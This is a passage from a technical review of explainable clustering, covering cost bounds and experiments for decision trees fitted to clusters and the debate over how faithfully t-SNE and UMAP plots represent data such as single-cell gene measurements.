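| At most: Laber and Murtinho, 2021 | d ln k | k d ln k |
| At most: Makarychev and Shan, 2021 | ln k · ln ln k | k ln k · ln ln k |
| At most: Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | 1 + H(k-1) | k ln ln k |
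| At least | about ln k | k |

When there are few features, the bound for k-means is better than the table suggests. Gupta and colleagues cite a bound by Charikar and Hu of $k^{1-2/d}$ times a power of ln k, where d is the number of features. With two features, the first factor is 1, so only the power of ln k remains.

Argov and Wagner still listed k ln ln k as the best k-means bound in late 2025. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports new results from an AI research agent that don't improve this bound. The agent proved that the 1 + H(k-1) guarantee for k-medians doesn't need randomness. It showed that only a limited set of thresholds matters and then searched all trees with those thresholds, which takes polynomial time if either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. It also extended the k-means result to objectives that raise the differences to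 a power p above 2, with a bound of $k^{p-1}$ ln ln k.

A low price of explainability doesn't make the best tree easy to find. For two clusters, a program can try every cut. For many clusters, Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for k-medians or k-means can guarantee a cost below about (ln k)/2 times that of the best threshold tree.

### Cost and agreement

All these bounds concern cost and don't directly limit disagreement with the original clusters. A tree can have high agreement and high cost, or low agreement and low cost. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, point out that a tree with few mistakes can still have a high cost, because the cost also depends on how bad each mistake is. In the example with 1,024 clusters, a balanced tree misplaces only about 10 of the 10,000 points in each cluster,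 so it has 99.9% agreement but at least five times the cost.

Even with equal agreement, costs can differ. Six single cuts misplace just two of the sixteen points when the labels are the k-means halves, which have a cost of 85.5:

| Cut | Points misplaced | k-means cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature below 2.5 or 4.5 | 2 | 112 | 31% |
| First feature below 3.5 | 2 | 104 | 22% |
| Second feature below 4.5 or 6.5 | 2 | 103.5 | 21% |
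| Second feature below 5.5 | 2 | 96 | 12% |

The mistake-minimising algorithm scores these six cuts equally. The purity criterion scores those in the first and third rows highest, so it never selects the cut with the lowest clustering objective.

A tree can also have a low k-means cost but agree poorly with the cluster labels. For the two diagonal rows, a cut at 5.5 on the second feature lowers the k-means cost from 168 to 96 but puts a quarter of the points in the wrong row. If single-link clustering or DBSCAN produced the labels, k-means cost is the wrong measure of how well the tree explains them, and agreement is better.

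The bounds are also worst cases. A price of explainability of 3.8 for ten clusters means that no dataset forces a higher factor, and most datasets will force a much lower one. Fleissner and colleagues proved a bound that depends on the data. For each pair of clusters, they find the feature that best separates the two averages, measured in units of the feature's typical deviation within clusters. The smallest such gap across all pairs gives a number q for the dataset. If extreme values are sufficiently rare in each cluster, the price of explainability for k-medians approaches 1 as q grows.

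This guarantee is useful only when the gaps are very large. Suppose the clusters have equal size and spread, and each feature has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. With q = 20, the formula gives a price of explainability of at most 1.14 for three clusters, but 10.8 for ten clusters, which is worse than the general bound of 3.8. With ten clusters, the formula gives 1.39 only when q reaches 100. Real clusters are rarely that distinct, yet Fleissner and colleagues cite experiments in which the price was close to 1 on several real datasets, so the formula is probably too pessimistic.

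The cube example shows why the assumption about extreme values matters. The gaps between clusters are far larger than the typical deviation, but on every feature each cluster has one point on the wrong side. Those points account for the whole increase in cost.

### More leaves, slanted questions and points set aside

There are three ways to make a tree more faithful, and each makes the explanation harder to read or narrower.

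A tree can have more than k leaves, with several leaves describing one cluster, as in the four-leaf tree for the two rows. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Makarychev and Shan for k-means in which each leaf counts as a cluster. With (1 + δ)k leaves, the k-means cost is at most proportional to (1/δ) ln² k · ln ln k instead of k. Even 10% more leaves changes how the bound grows, although, because of the constants, the benefit may appear only when k is large. The reader also has to follow a longer tree and descriptions such as "low on both features, or high on the first and medium on the second", which for row A hides a simple pattern.

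A slanted, or oblique, question compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Argov and Wagner report that trees with such questions can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, so there is no price of explainability. This is possible because the border between two k-means clusters is where a weighted sum of features equals a threshold. A tree can test whether a point is closer to centre 1 or centre 2, then compare the closer one with centre 3, and so on through all k centres. But each question may involve every feature, so with 2,308 genes the reader is no better off than with the list of centroids.

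A compromise is to allow only a few features in each question. Slanted questions are easiest to read when the combination of features means something. Doctors already use systolic minus diastolic blood pressure, for instance, but 0.3 times age plus 0.7 times income in thousands is hard to interpret. If an analyst suspects that a difference or ratio matters, the simplest approach is to add it as a new feature. Once the difference between the two features is added, an ordinary threshold tree separates the two rows with one question.

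**Points set aside.** The analyst can also set aside the points that a k-leaf tree gets wrong and present the tree as an exact description of the rest. In the three-cluster example, setting aside one of the 1,002 points removes the greedy tree's enormous cost. The number of points set aside equals the number of errors, so the tree is no more accurate, but the misplaced points appear as unexplained instead of as members of the wrong cluster.

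However, the choice of points to set aside can change how the clusters appear. For the two rows, a cut at 3.5 on the second feature sets aside the upper half of row A, and a cut at 7.5 sets aside the lower half of row B. Either cut leaves twelve points and an exact tree. But the tree assigns new cases that resemble the excluded points to a cluster without any warning. Under the first cut, a new point at (6, 6) would go into row B. An analyst who uses this variant needs to report how many points each cluster lost and where they were.

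## Computational tests of trees fitted to clusters

The bounds on the price of explainability describe the worst possible data, so an analyst can learn little from them about the tree that a typical table of patients or customers will produce. Experiments are more informative, but their results seem to conflict. In some, small trees reproduce the clusters almost perfectly, while in others most points that match a cluster's rule belong to a different cluster. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team measured, which clusters it tried to explain and how large it let the trees grow.

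### Trees with more leaves than clusters

*ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) measured how much a tree raises the k-means cost in practice. The tests used two synthetic datasets and ten real ones, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 581,012 patches of forest. For each dataset, the researchers ran k-means with k equal to the number of known classes, fitted several kinds of tree, and divided each tree's cost by the cost of the original clusters. With one leaf per cluster, trees from the mistake-minimising algorithm typically had a cost 5% to 30% higher than k-means, far less than the worst-case bound allows.

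Their own method then adds leaves:

1. Start from the mistake-minimising tree with k leaves, and keep the k original centres fixed.
2. For every leaf, find the cut that most lowers the total squared distance if each side takes the label of whichever original centre suits it best.
3. Make the best of these cuts, and repeat until the tree reaches the size that the analyst chose.

Splitting a leaf cannot raise this total, because both sides could keep the leaf's old label. In the sixteen-point example, a cut at 5.5 on the second feature puts two points in the wrong k-means cluster and gives a total of 96. A third leaf corrects one of them and lowers the total to 89.1. A fourth corrects the other and lowers it to 85.5, the same as k-means.

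With between 2k and 4k leaves, the cost came within 1% to 2% of k-means on eleven of the twelve datasets. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022), in *Optimal Interpretable Clustering Using Oblique Decision Trees*, ran the same algorithms while testing a rival method. The table gives the increase in k-means cost that they found:

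| Data | Features | Clusters | Greedy purity tree, one leaf per cluster | Mistake-minimising tree, one leaf per cluster | Expanded tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 103 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% with 40 leaves |
| FIFA 19 (football players) | 80 | 10 | 9.8% | 4.3% | 2.0% with 40 leaves |
| MNIST (images of digits) | 784 | 10 | 11.5% | 14.3% | 1.8% with 1,024 leaves |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) | 784 | 10 | 23.3% | 28.3% | 2.5% with 1,024 leaves |
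| Letter (shape statistics of letters) | 16 | 26 | 30.6% | 35.0% | 2.9% with 1,024 leaves |

The two tabular datasets support the optimistic result. The other three do not, because a tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read. The Letter data have only 16 features, so the number of clusters can be an obstacle even when there are few features. The mistake-minimising tree does better than the greedy one on the first two datasets and worse on the last three, even though only the greedy tree has an unbounded worst case.

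### What a small increase in cost means

A 2% increase in the squared distance within clusters can be excellent or poor, depending on how much k-means reduced that distance. Random labels leave almost all of the total squared distance within the clusters. For the sixteen points, this total is 232, or 2.7 times what remains after k-means, so a tree within a few percent of k-means has kept nearly all of the reduction. In the earlier example of three round clusters with 100 features, the average squared distance to the centre is 100 with the right clusters and about 112 with random labels, so any tree on those data, however wrong, is at most about 12% worse than k-means.

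Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán report this baseline for two collections of documents, which they clustered with spherical k-means, a variant that compares the angles between documents instead of squared distances. On 47,000 documents from Web of Science, the loss was only 5.8% higher with random labels than with the best clustering, and 2.9% higher with a greedy seven-leaf tree, so the tree gave up half of the clustering's improvement over random labels. On 46,000 Amazon reviews, the figures were 13.1% for random labels and 2.1% for a twelve-leaf tree, which gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

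The figures from Frost and colleagues have no such baseline. Their 1% to 2% is strong evidence for the iris flowers, which have four features, and weaker evidence for a set of 18,846 newsgroup messages with 1,893 word counts. An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the share of the reduction in cost that survives in the tree:

$$\frac{\text{total squared distance} - \text{cost of the tree}}{\text{total squared distance} - \text{cost of k-means}}$$

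For the single cut at 5.5 on the sixteen points, this is 136 / 146.5, or 93%.

### The pixel problem

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. A tree with ten leaves contains nine questions, so it uses at most nine of these features. Frost and colleagues conjecture that single pixels cannot capture the clusters, and none of the methods they tested reached the k-means cost on these images.

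K-means uses all the values at once, while a threshold tree uses only one at each split. Suppose two clusters of images differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of the 3,072 values, and the values vary independently. The best cut on one value misplaces 46% of the images, which is little better than guessing. A cut on the average of all the values misplaces almost none, because the small differences add up while the random variation mostly cancels out. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

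More leaves can lower the cost, but even an accurate tree explains a cluster only if each feature in it already means something to the reader. A rule such as "the red value in row 12, column 20 is below 97" may be accurate, but it doesn't explain the cluster. That pixel may show sky in one photograph and fur in the next, and shifting the picture slightly changes the pixel's value but not what the picture shows.

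Oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, do better on images. Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán add a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. On Fashion-MNIST, an oblique tree with 11 leaves had a k-means objective 1.7% higher than k-means itself and used about 80 of the 784 pixels per question. With about 43 pixels per question, the objective was 5.2% higher. A greedy threshold tree needed 1,024 leaves to match the objective of the 80-pixel tree.

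Displaying the weights of a question as a picture helps the reader interpret it. One of the k-means clusters on Fashion-MNIST was about half sandals and a quarter shirts, T-shirts and dresses. An 11-leaf oblique tree gave this cluster two leaves, one with about 70% sandals and the other with about 70% shirts, T-shirts and dresses. The question that separated them relied on pixels near the ankle of a shoe. The extra leaf therefore also showed that the cluster was a mixture. Such pictures are readable because the clothes are centred and face the same way. Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs can be anywhere in the frame, so the weights would probably be much harder to interpret.

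### Agreement with the cluster labels

Cost and agreement can also conflict on real data. On some of their datasets, Frost and colleagues found that a greedy tree matched the k-means labels more closely than their own tree but had a higher cost. They conclude that trees should optimise cost, which is good advice only for k-means clusters.

Argov and Wagner measured agreement directly in their tests of SpEx, which chooses cuts that separate few pairs of points from the same cluster. They used the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of points that are together in both partitions or apart in both. The index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for the match expected by chance. It is stricter than the share of matching points. For example, a single cut that puts 75% of the sixteen points in the right row scores only 0.20.

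The next table compares trees with the clusters they were meant to explain. Each tree has one leaf per cluster. Spectral clustering divides a network of near neighbours where links are few, so it can find irregularly shaped clusters. The k-means trees in the last column come from an algorithm by Esfandiari and colleagues, which refines the mistake-minimising method to favour more balanced cuts.

| Data | Features | Greedy tree, spectral clusters | SpEx, spectral clusters | Greedy tree, k-means clusters | Esfandiari tree, k-means clusters |
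|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 16 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MNIST | 512 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Caltech 101 | 512 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Newsgroups | 768 | -0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

SpEx clearly improves on the greedy tree wherever the greedy tree fails, but even the best of these trees describe the clusters poorly outside the first row. Data size is not the main cause, since the bean dataset (13,611 beans) is larger than the newsgroup dataset (11,314 messages). On three small datasets of measured features, the index for spectral clusters was between 0.79 and 0.89 for both methods.

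The difference comes from the features. The beans have 16 measurements, but for the other four datasets Argov and Wagner used neural-network embeddings of the images and texts. Embeddings spread the information about a cluster over hundreds of numbers, much as images spread it over pixels, and the individual numbers have no names. Even if a tree on embeddings had an index of 1, its rules would compare something like "number 212" with 0.03. These results are useful for comparing algorithms but are little evidence of whether trees can explain images or messages to a person.

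### Coverage and separation error

Cost and agreement judge a whole tree. Ofek and Somech (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, judged the rule for each cluster separately, using two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{points of the cluster that match the rule}}{\text{points of the cluster}}$$

$$\text{separation error} = \frac{\text{points from other clusters that match the rule}}{\text{all points that match the rule}}$$

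Suppose the rule for cluster 0 is "aged 17 to 34 with at most 12 years of schooling". If 92 of the cluster's 100 members and 4 people outside it match the rule, the coverage is 0.92 and the separation error is 4/96, or about 0.04. A rule with no conditions has perfect coverage but a high separation error, so a reader needs both numbers.

The benchmark contains 98 clusterings of 19 public datasets, which have between 168 and 1.7 million rows. The clusterings come from five algorithms, including k-means, DBSCAN and spectral clustering, applied to data prepared in different ways. Ofek and Somech dropped clusterings with a silhouette score below 0.1 to avoid having to explain nearly random groups. The post-hoc trees had at most five questions on any path, and each path from the top to a leaf counted as a rule.

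The trees' best rule for each cluster had an average coverage of 0.68 and an average separation error of 0.61. For a cluster of 1,000 points, a rule with these values would match 680 members and about 1,060 outsiders. The trees scored 0.58 on a combined measure, which averages coverage, one minus the separation error, and one divided by the number of conditions. Cluster-Explorer, which searches directly for short combinations of conditions that cover at least 80% of a cluster with a separation error of at most 0.3, scored 0.84.

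These figures look incompatible with trees that come within 2% of the k-means cost, but several features of the test lower the scores of the trees:

- **One rule per cluster.** The four-leaf tree that separates the two rows of the sixteen points without error gives each row two leaves of four points. Judged by its best single path, its coverage is 0.5, although its agreement is 100%.
- **Few questions.** The mistake-minimising trees that Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán fitted for ten clusters had up to nine questions on a path, and the one for 26 clusters had 25. Five questions are fewer than such trees need, though more than many readers want.
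- **The reward for short rules.** A one-condition rule with full coverage and a separation error of 0.5 has a combined score of 0.83. A flawless rule with four conditions has a score of only 0.75. The average for the length part was 0.67, which means that the best-scoring rules mostly had one or two conditions, and this may account for some of the errors.
- **The clusters themselves.** Ten of the sixteen procedures applied PCA before clustering, so the algorithm worked on weighted sums while the trees had to use the original features. Cluster-Explorer's own score was 0.91 for k-means clusters and 0.77 for those of affinity propagation, which are less regular, and the trees showed similar differences.

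A separation error of 0.61 is still unacceptable for an analyst who publishes one short rule per cluster. But that error was measured for short single rules on many kinds of clusters, whereas Frost and colleagues tested complete trees with several leaves per cluster, and only on k-means clusters.

The trees also did worse on larger problems. Their combined score fell by 55% on datasets with over a million rows, by 49% as the number of clusters rose to 15 or more, and by 26% on datasets with over 100 columns. The effect of rows is hard to interpret, because only three of the datasets have over a million. Copying every row ten times would change neither the best tree nor its coverage, so the drop probably reflects something else about those three datasets. The trees do worse with more clusters because they have a limited number of leaves. A tree with five questions per path has at most 32,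 too few for the 70 clusters in further tests on simulated data, where the trees scored below 0.05.

### Trees that shape the clusters

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their objection to post-hoc trees on nine synthetic datasets with known groups. They compared k-means, a tree fitted to the k-means labels, and ICOT, whose tree forms the clusters itself. ICOT had a higher silhouette score than the post-hoc tree on six datasets and the same score on three. On the Hepta data, k-means scored 0.702, the post-hoc tree 0.373 and ICOT 0.455, so ICOT recovered about a quarter of the score that the post-hoc tree had lost. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to clusters that cannot be separated by cuts parallel to the axes.

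The comparison favours ICOT because it optimises such cluster scores directly and the post-hoc tree doesn't. The wrong partition also often had the higher silhouette, as with the two diagonal rows. On five of the nine datasets, ICOT's clusters scored higher than the true groups, for example 0.629 against 0.295 on a dataset called Target.

Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán also adjust the clusters to suit the tree. Their program alternates between refitting the tree and adjusting the clusters, with a penalty for every point that the tree labels differently. It raises the penalty until the tree and clusters match. Their threshold trees were only slightly better than the expanded trees of Frost and colleagues. With about 40 leaves, the extra cost fell from 1.95% to 1.70% on the football data and from 0.08% to zero on the census data. Most of their improvement on images came from slanted questions.

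Multi-way trees allow more than two answers to a question, such as three age ranges. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* divides each feature into ranges, lists every possible combination of conditions, and picks the set of combinations that covers every point once with the lowest k-means cost. The paper uses the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with known classes on four datasets of 210 to 845 rows. With the number of clusters chosen by silhouette score, the multi-way tree scored 0.614 on wheat kernels and 0.595 on customer data, while a post-hoc tree scored 0.497 and 0.502. For the kernels, the multi-way tree had one question with three answers, and the post-hoc tree had paths of up to three questions. On the other two datasets, both trees scored at most 0.2, so neither found the known classes. On 845 rows, the multi-way search took 25 seconds and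 the post-hoc tree took less than one.

Kernel k-means measures distances after a nonlinear transformation of the features, so it can find clusters that ordinary k-means cannot, such as two interlocking crescents. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* extends the mistake-minimising algorithm to these clusters. Each split in the tree tests whether one feature lies between two numbers, which keeps it easy to read. Argov and Wagner later compared such trees with the kernel clusters on five small datasets and found an index between 0.85 and 0.99 on four of them, but 0.58 on the fifth. On larger datasets, the method ran out of memory or took more than three hours.

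On the breast cancer data in that comparison, the index between the tree and the kernel clusters was 0.93, but the index between those clusters and the known diagnoses was only 0.12. The two clusters from ordinary k-means had an index of 0.49 with the diagnoses, and trees reproduced them exactly. The trees' agreement with the clusters alone would not have shown which clustering was closer to the diagnoses.

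### Tests by rivals

In every study above, researchers tested their own method against others and chose the datasets, measures and limits on tree size. The results for a rival's method are therefore often the most informative, especially when they are favourable. A competing team's football and census results support Frost and colleagues' claim about trees with 2k to 4k leaves. Argov and Wagner concede that the Esfandiari algorithm is generally better than SpEx for k-means clusters.

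ICOT did less well in the multi-way study. With the number of clusters chosen by silhouette score, its index on the customer data was 0.550, against 0.502 for the post-hoc tree, but it was level or slightly behind on the other three datasets. The team wrote its own version of ICOT and started it from the post-hoc tree, which may have limited its results.

The greedy tree is the usual baseline, and its results vary the most, from nearly perfect on small tables to nearly random on embeddings. A comparison with it alone can make a new method look much stronger than it is. Analysts can run several of these methods on their own data. Frost and colleagues built all their trees in under 15 minutes on a laptop, including those for 50,000 images.

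## Computational tests of projections

An analyst can test a tree by counting the points it puts in the right cluster. A projection doesn't assign points to clusters, so researchers compare the distances and neighbours in the plot with those in the data. The result depends heavily on whether they compare distances or neighbours, and a dispute among biologists about plots of single cells came largely from that choice.

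### Neighbours kept and distances kept

Neighbour recall is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the data that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the plot. If $N_i$ is the set of point i's neighbours in the data and $M_i$ the set in the plot, then for n points

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i} |N_i \cap M_i|$$

A plot with randomly placed points scores about k/(n - 1), or 0.1% for 10 neighbours among 10,000 points. For larger-scale structure, the usual measure is the correlation, over all pairs of points, between distance in the data and distance in the plot.

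We can plot the sixteen points on a line using only their first principal component. The two nearest neighbours of (4, 4) are (3, 3) and (5, 5) in the data, but (2, 6) and (1, 5) on the line, both from the other row, so this point keeps neither neighbour. Over all sixteen points, the line keeps 10 of 32 neighbours, a recall of 31% (if ties in the data go to a point's own row). The distance correlation is still 0.97, because most of the 120 pairs are far apart along the rows and the line reproduces those distances well even though it mixes the rows.

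The same conflict appears in real data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review, applied six methods to text, human genotypes and two sets of brain cells. t-SNE kept the most near neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which places points to reproduce all the distances, had the highest correlations between original and projected distances. But on 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, PCA and multidimensional scaling produced a blur because the distances between paragraphs were all similar, while t-SNE and UMAP showed groups that matched topics such as mathematics and video games.

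*Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) makes this trade-off adjustable. The method starts from a clustering of the data, draws each cluster separately, and then shifts and rotates the drawings so that the distances between clusters match the data as closely as possible. A single scaling factor multiplies all the distances between clusters. For ten equidistant clusters, a factor of 1 placed them in a ring with room for only about four, so they overlapped, and a factor of 2 removed almost all the overlap. The reader then knows how much the plot is meant to stretch the gaps, which t-SNE doesn't reveal. But the method draws whatever clusters the analyst supplies, so the plot is not evidence that they exist.

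### Groups that merge and groups that split

Neighbour recall for a small k can overlook changes to whole clusters. If a plot shrinks a cluster to a tenth of its width but keeps its points in the same arrangement, every point may keep all its neighbours. Jeon therefore treats group-level errors separately. False groups occur when the plot merges separate clusters, and missing groups occur when it breaks one cluster into several. If UMAP splits a real cluster into two islands, for example, the error counts as a missing group because the original group no longer appears whole.

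Two scores, steadiness and cohesiveness, capture these errors. Steadiness measures how well clusters in the plot stay together in the data, so false groups lower it. Cohesiveness measures how well clusters in the data stay together in the plot, so missing groups lower it. The line through the sixteen points would have low steadiness because one stretch of the line contains points from two rows.

An analyst who has class labels can use a simpler score, the silhouette of the classes in the plot. Jeon objects that this rewards any plot that separates the classes, even if they overlap in the data, and so favours t-SNE and UMAP. The remedy is to measure how separate the classes are in both the data and the plot, then score how well the two measurements agree.

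### The dispute over single-cell plots

Single-cell biologists typically measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, reduce the data to a few dozen principal components, and plot those in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested such plots on data from mouse embryos, mouse brains and cell cultures, and concluded that the plots do more harm than good, even for exploration.

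They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest in the plot, using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of cells on either list. This distance averaged above 0.7 throughout. With m shared neighbours, it equals 1 - m/(60 - m), so 0.7 means about 14 shared neighbours, and the plots kept at most about 46% of the original neighbours on average. Some of this loss happens before the plot is made, because the principal components also kept few of the original neighbours, particularly in the larger datasets.

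The projections preserved larger structures no better. When Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings in the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the gene data. They also found more than 2.5 million small groups of cells that were equidistant in the gene data. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but the UMAP plot scattered both kinds equally. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within such groups rose 4-fold to 200-fold in the plot.

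Some distortion of this kind is inevitable in a plane. Chari and Pachter overstate the case when they add that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number comes from a formula for how many dimensions are enough for any dataset, and real data can need far fewer. In their own tests, principal components in higher dimensions largely preserved the ratios that the plots distorted.

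Their most practical test compared two programs that merge data from cells measured with different technologies. Both programs mixed the same pancreas cells about equally well in the merged data, but the UMAP plots showed good mixing for one and poor mixing for the other. A biologist who chose between them by eye would have relied on a difference that was not in the data.

Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any chosen outline, including an elephant, while preserving the distances between them as far as possible. The elephant plots kept the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and kept the spread within each type better. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary.

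Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result and disputed what it means. Both of the scores concern distances, and a PCA plot did best on them, although it visibly mixed the cell types. They added four other measures on the same three datasets:

- **Cell type of the neighbours.** In t-SNE and UMAP plots, the 10 nearest neighbours gave the right cell type for over 90% of cells, against less than 62% for PCA and the elephant.
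- **Neighbour recall.** t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15% of the 10 nearest neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5%.
- **Silhouette of the cell types in the plot.** t-SNE and UMAP scored more than 0.3 higher.
- **Match between clusters found in the plot and the cell types.** On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, t-SNE and UMAP were more than 0.25 ahead.

These results refute the comparison with the elephant, but they don't contradict Chari and Pachter's figures on neighbours, since recall in Lause and colleagues' own tests was below 40% for every method. The teams differ on how much the lost neighbours matter. If a cell has a thousand others of its type at nearly the same distance, a projection can replace all ten of its nearest neighbours with others that are almost as close, and the reader would still see the right cell type around it. That is good enough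 for a biologist who wants to see cell types, but not for one who wants to know which individual cells resemble each other most.

Lause and colleagues acknowledge that the cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, which weakens the evidence. Chari and Pachter had already noted that common software passes one list of near neighbours to both the clustering program and the plotting program, so some agreement between the two is built in. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells of known types and got the same results. The simulation shows that t-SNE and UMAP can separate real types, but it doesn't test whether they also show separate groups in data that has none.

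The silhouette result is the most ambiguous. The cell types were much more separate in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the gene data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that the original distances are too noisy to be worth preserving, but it is a distortion by Jeon's standard. Either interpretation can be right, depending on the data. The plot cannot show which is right, since the impostor dataset of Bergam and colleagues gave almost the same t-SNE plot as the real cells. The reply also deals only with the elephant, so it does not weaken the evidence about merged datasets.

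### What the two sides have said since

Lause and colleagues agreed from the start that the plots distort distances and nobody should run calculations on them. De Bodt and colleagues, whose review Kobak co-led, go further and tell readers not to interpret the distance between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots, not to support definitive claims with a plot, and to report a measure such as neighbour recall when a plot matters to the argument. They also give examples of misleading plots. A person with parents from different continents may land inside one population's cluster instead of between the two. In data on developing brain tissue, UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters and hid the continuous development that other methods revealed.

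They still defend the plots for exploration. Their best evidence is a list of findings made that way, including clusters of retracted papers in a map of biomedical research. They also point out that clustering distorts data, arguably more than the plots do, because it reduces every cell to a label.

Chari and Pachter had conceded in 2023 that the plots can reflect broad features such as distances between cell types. They would accept the plots as cartoons drawn after the analysis, and they recommend heatmaps of the genes that define each cluster, tree diagrams of the clusters, and calculations in the original data. In a 2024 blog post quoted in Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), Pachter repeated the criticism without narrowing it, saying that UMAP distorts distances, local structure and global structure.

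Others take positions in between. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but wants it kept out of publications. Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, argue that neighbour recall is a poor measure. Using their own measure, which compares networks of points, they found that UMAP and t-SNE preserve structure well, while arbitrary shapes do not. This support is weak so far, because the conference abstract reporting it gives neither a formula nor scores.

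So neither side now defends taking measurements from the plot. They still disagree about whether looking at a plot helps an analyst form good hypotheses, and scoring the plot alone cannot test that.

### Clusters that t-SNE fails to show

The tests above measure how a plot distorts the clusters it shows, but t-SNE can also fail to show clusters at all. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE is not optimized to reveal clusters in data*, examined five real datasets, ranging from 58,000 sensor readings from a space shuttle to 11 million simulated particle collisions. When they sorted the similarities between points by cluster, the high ones were concentrated within clusters, so the clusters were present in the similarities that t-SNE is designed to match. But three of the t-SNE plots each looked like a single diamond made of many small pieces, one looked like a ball, and one looked like a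 tangle of hair.

On the three smaller datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and several versions of the formula for similarity in the plot, but neither change helped. They also tried two other optimization programs. One matched the similarities better than the standard program on all three datasets, but its plots still showed no major clusters. A method from Yang's own group showed the clusters clearly, although its plots matched the similarities less well by t-SNE's criterion. This is good evidence that the problem is the criterion, not the search for the best plot.

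They also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the mathematical guarantees for t-SNE. In two standard collections of images, 23% and 48% of the pairs within clusters fell short of the minimum similarity that Linderman and Steinerberger require. None of the seven datasets tested had the separation that Arora and colleagues require. t-SNE can still work when these conditions aren't met, since both image collections are standard demonstrations of the method, but the guarantees are of little use for typical data.

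### Whether the clusters could appear

When expected clusters are absent from a plot, the cause may be the data, the settings or the layout. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate these by examining the links between points before the program draws anything. For t-SNE and UMAP, the links are the neighbour similarities. Each point then gets two scores:

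$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{total weight of links to points with the same label}}{\text{total weight of all links}}$$

Recall (not the neighbour recall above) measures how well the links hold a cluster together. Its strict form is the share of the other points with the same label that link directly to a given point. Its lenient form counts a point as missing only if no chain of links within the cluster reaches it. Among the sixteen points, (3, 3) has a precision of 0.96 at a perplexity of 2.9 and 0.83 at 5.5.

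Van der Hoorn and colleagues demonstrate the scores on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, precision is perfect, but there are so few links that t-SNE breaks each cluster into many fragments. At 5, chains of links connect all the points in each cluster. Precision falls to 0.92 at a perplexity of 80 and to 0.37 at 149, where most of the link weight joins points from different clusters.

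Their real example is a set of 19,029 nerve fibres from eight known bundles in the brain. At the default settings, several bundles appear in pieces. The scores suggested a perplexity of 606, and 1,331 for the most fragmented bundle, compared with the usual 5 to 50. This raises a doubt about Yang and colleagues' tests, which stopped at a perplexity of 150 on datasets of 58,000 points or more. The similarities in those tests had high precision, but there may have been too few links to hold the large clusters together. Simply raising the perplexity doesn't solve the problem, because at the values that suited the fragmented bundle, other bundles began to merge.

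The scores can also expose errors in the layout. In one UMAP plot of the fibres, one bundle cut another in two. Recall for the divided bundle was high, so its points were all connected in the data, and another run with the same settings drew it in one piece. In a different dataset, which had 735 recordings of people's movements labelled with six activities, precision was low for all but one activity. The links suggested three groups, and three clusters fitted to the data matched them much better than the six labels did.

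This check needs labels, which come from a clustering algorithm if there are no known classes. It also uses only the links, so the impostor dataset would get the same t-SNE scores as the real cells.

### Plots that change and plots that don't

The divided bundle shows that two runs of UMAP on the same data can disagree. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP at its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the plots to align them, then measured the remaining differences, which varied enormously between datasets. On one dataset, made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

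On another dataset, the runs agreed almost perfectly but were still misleading. The points came from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which has one smooth centre and no clusters, yet every run showed the same patches of higher and lower density. Plotting each point at its median position over 1,000 runs gave nearly the same picture as a single run.

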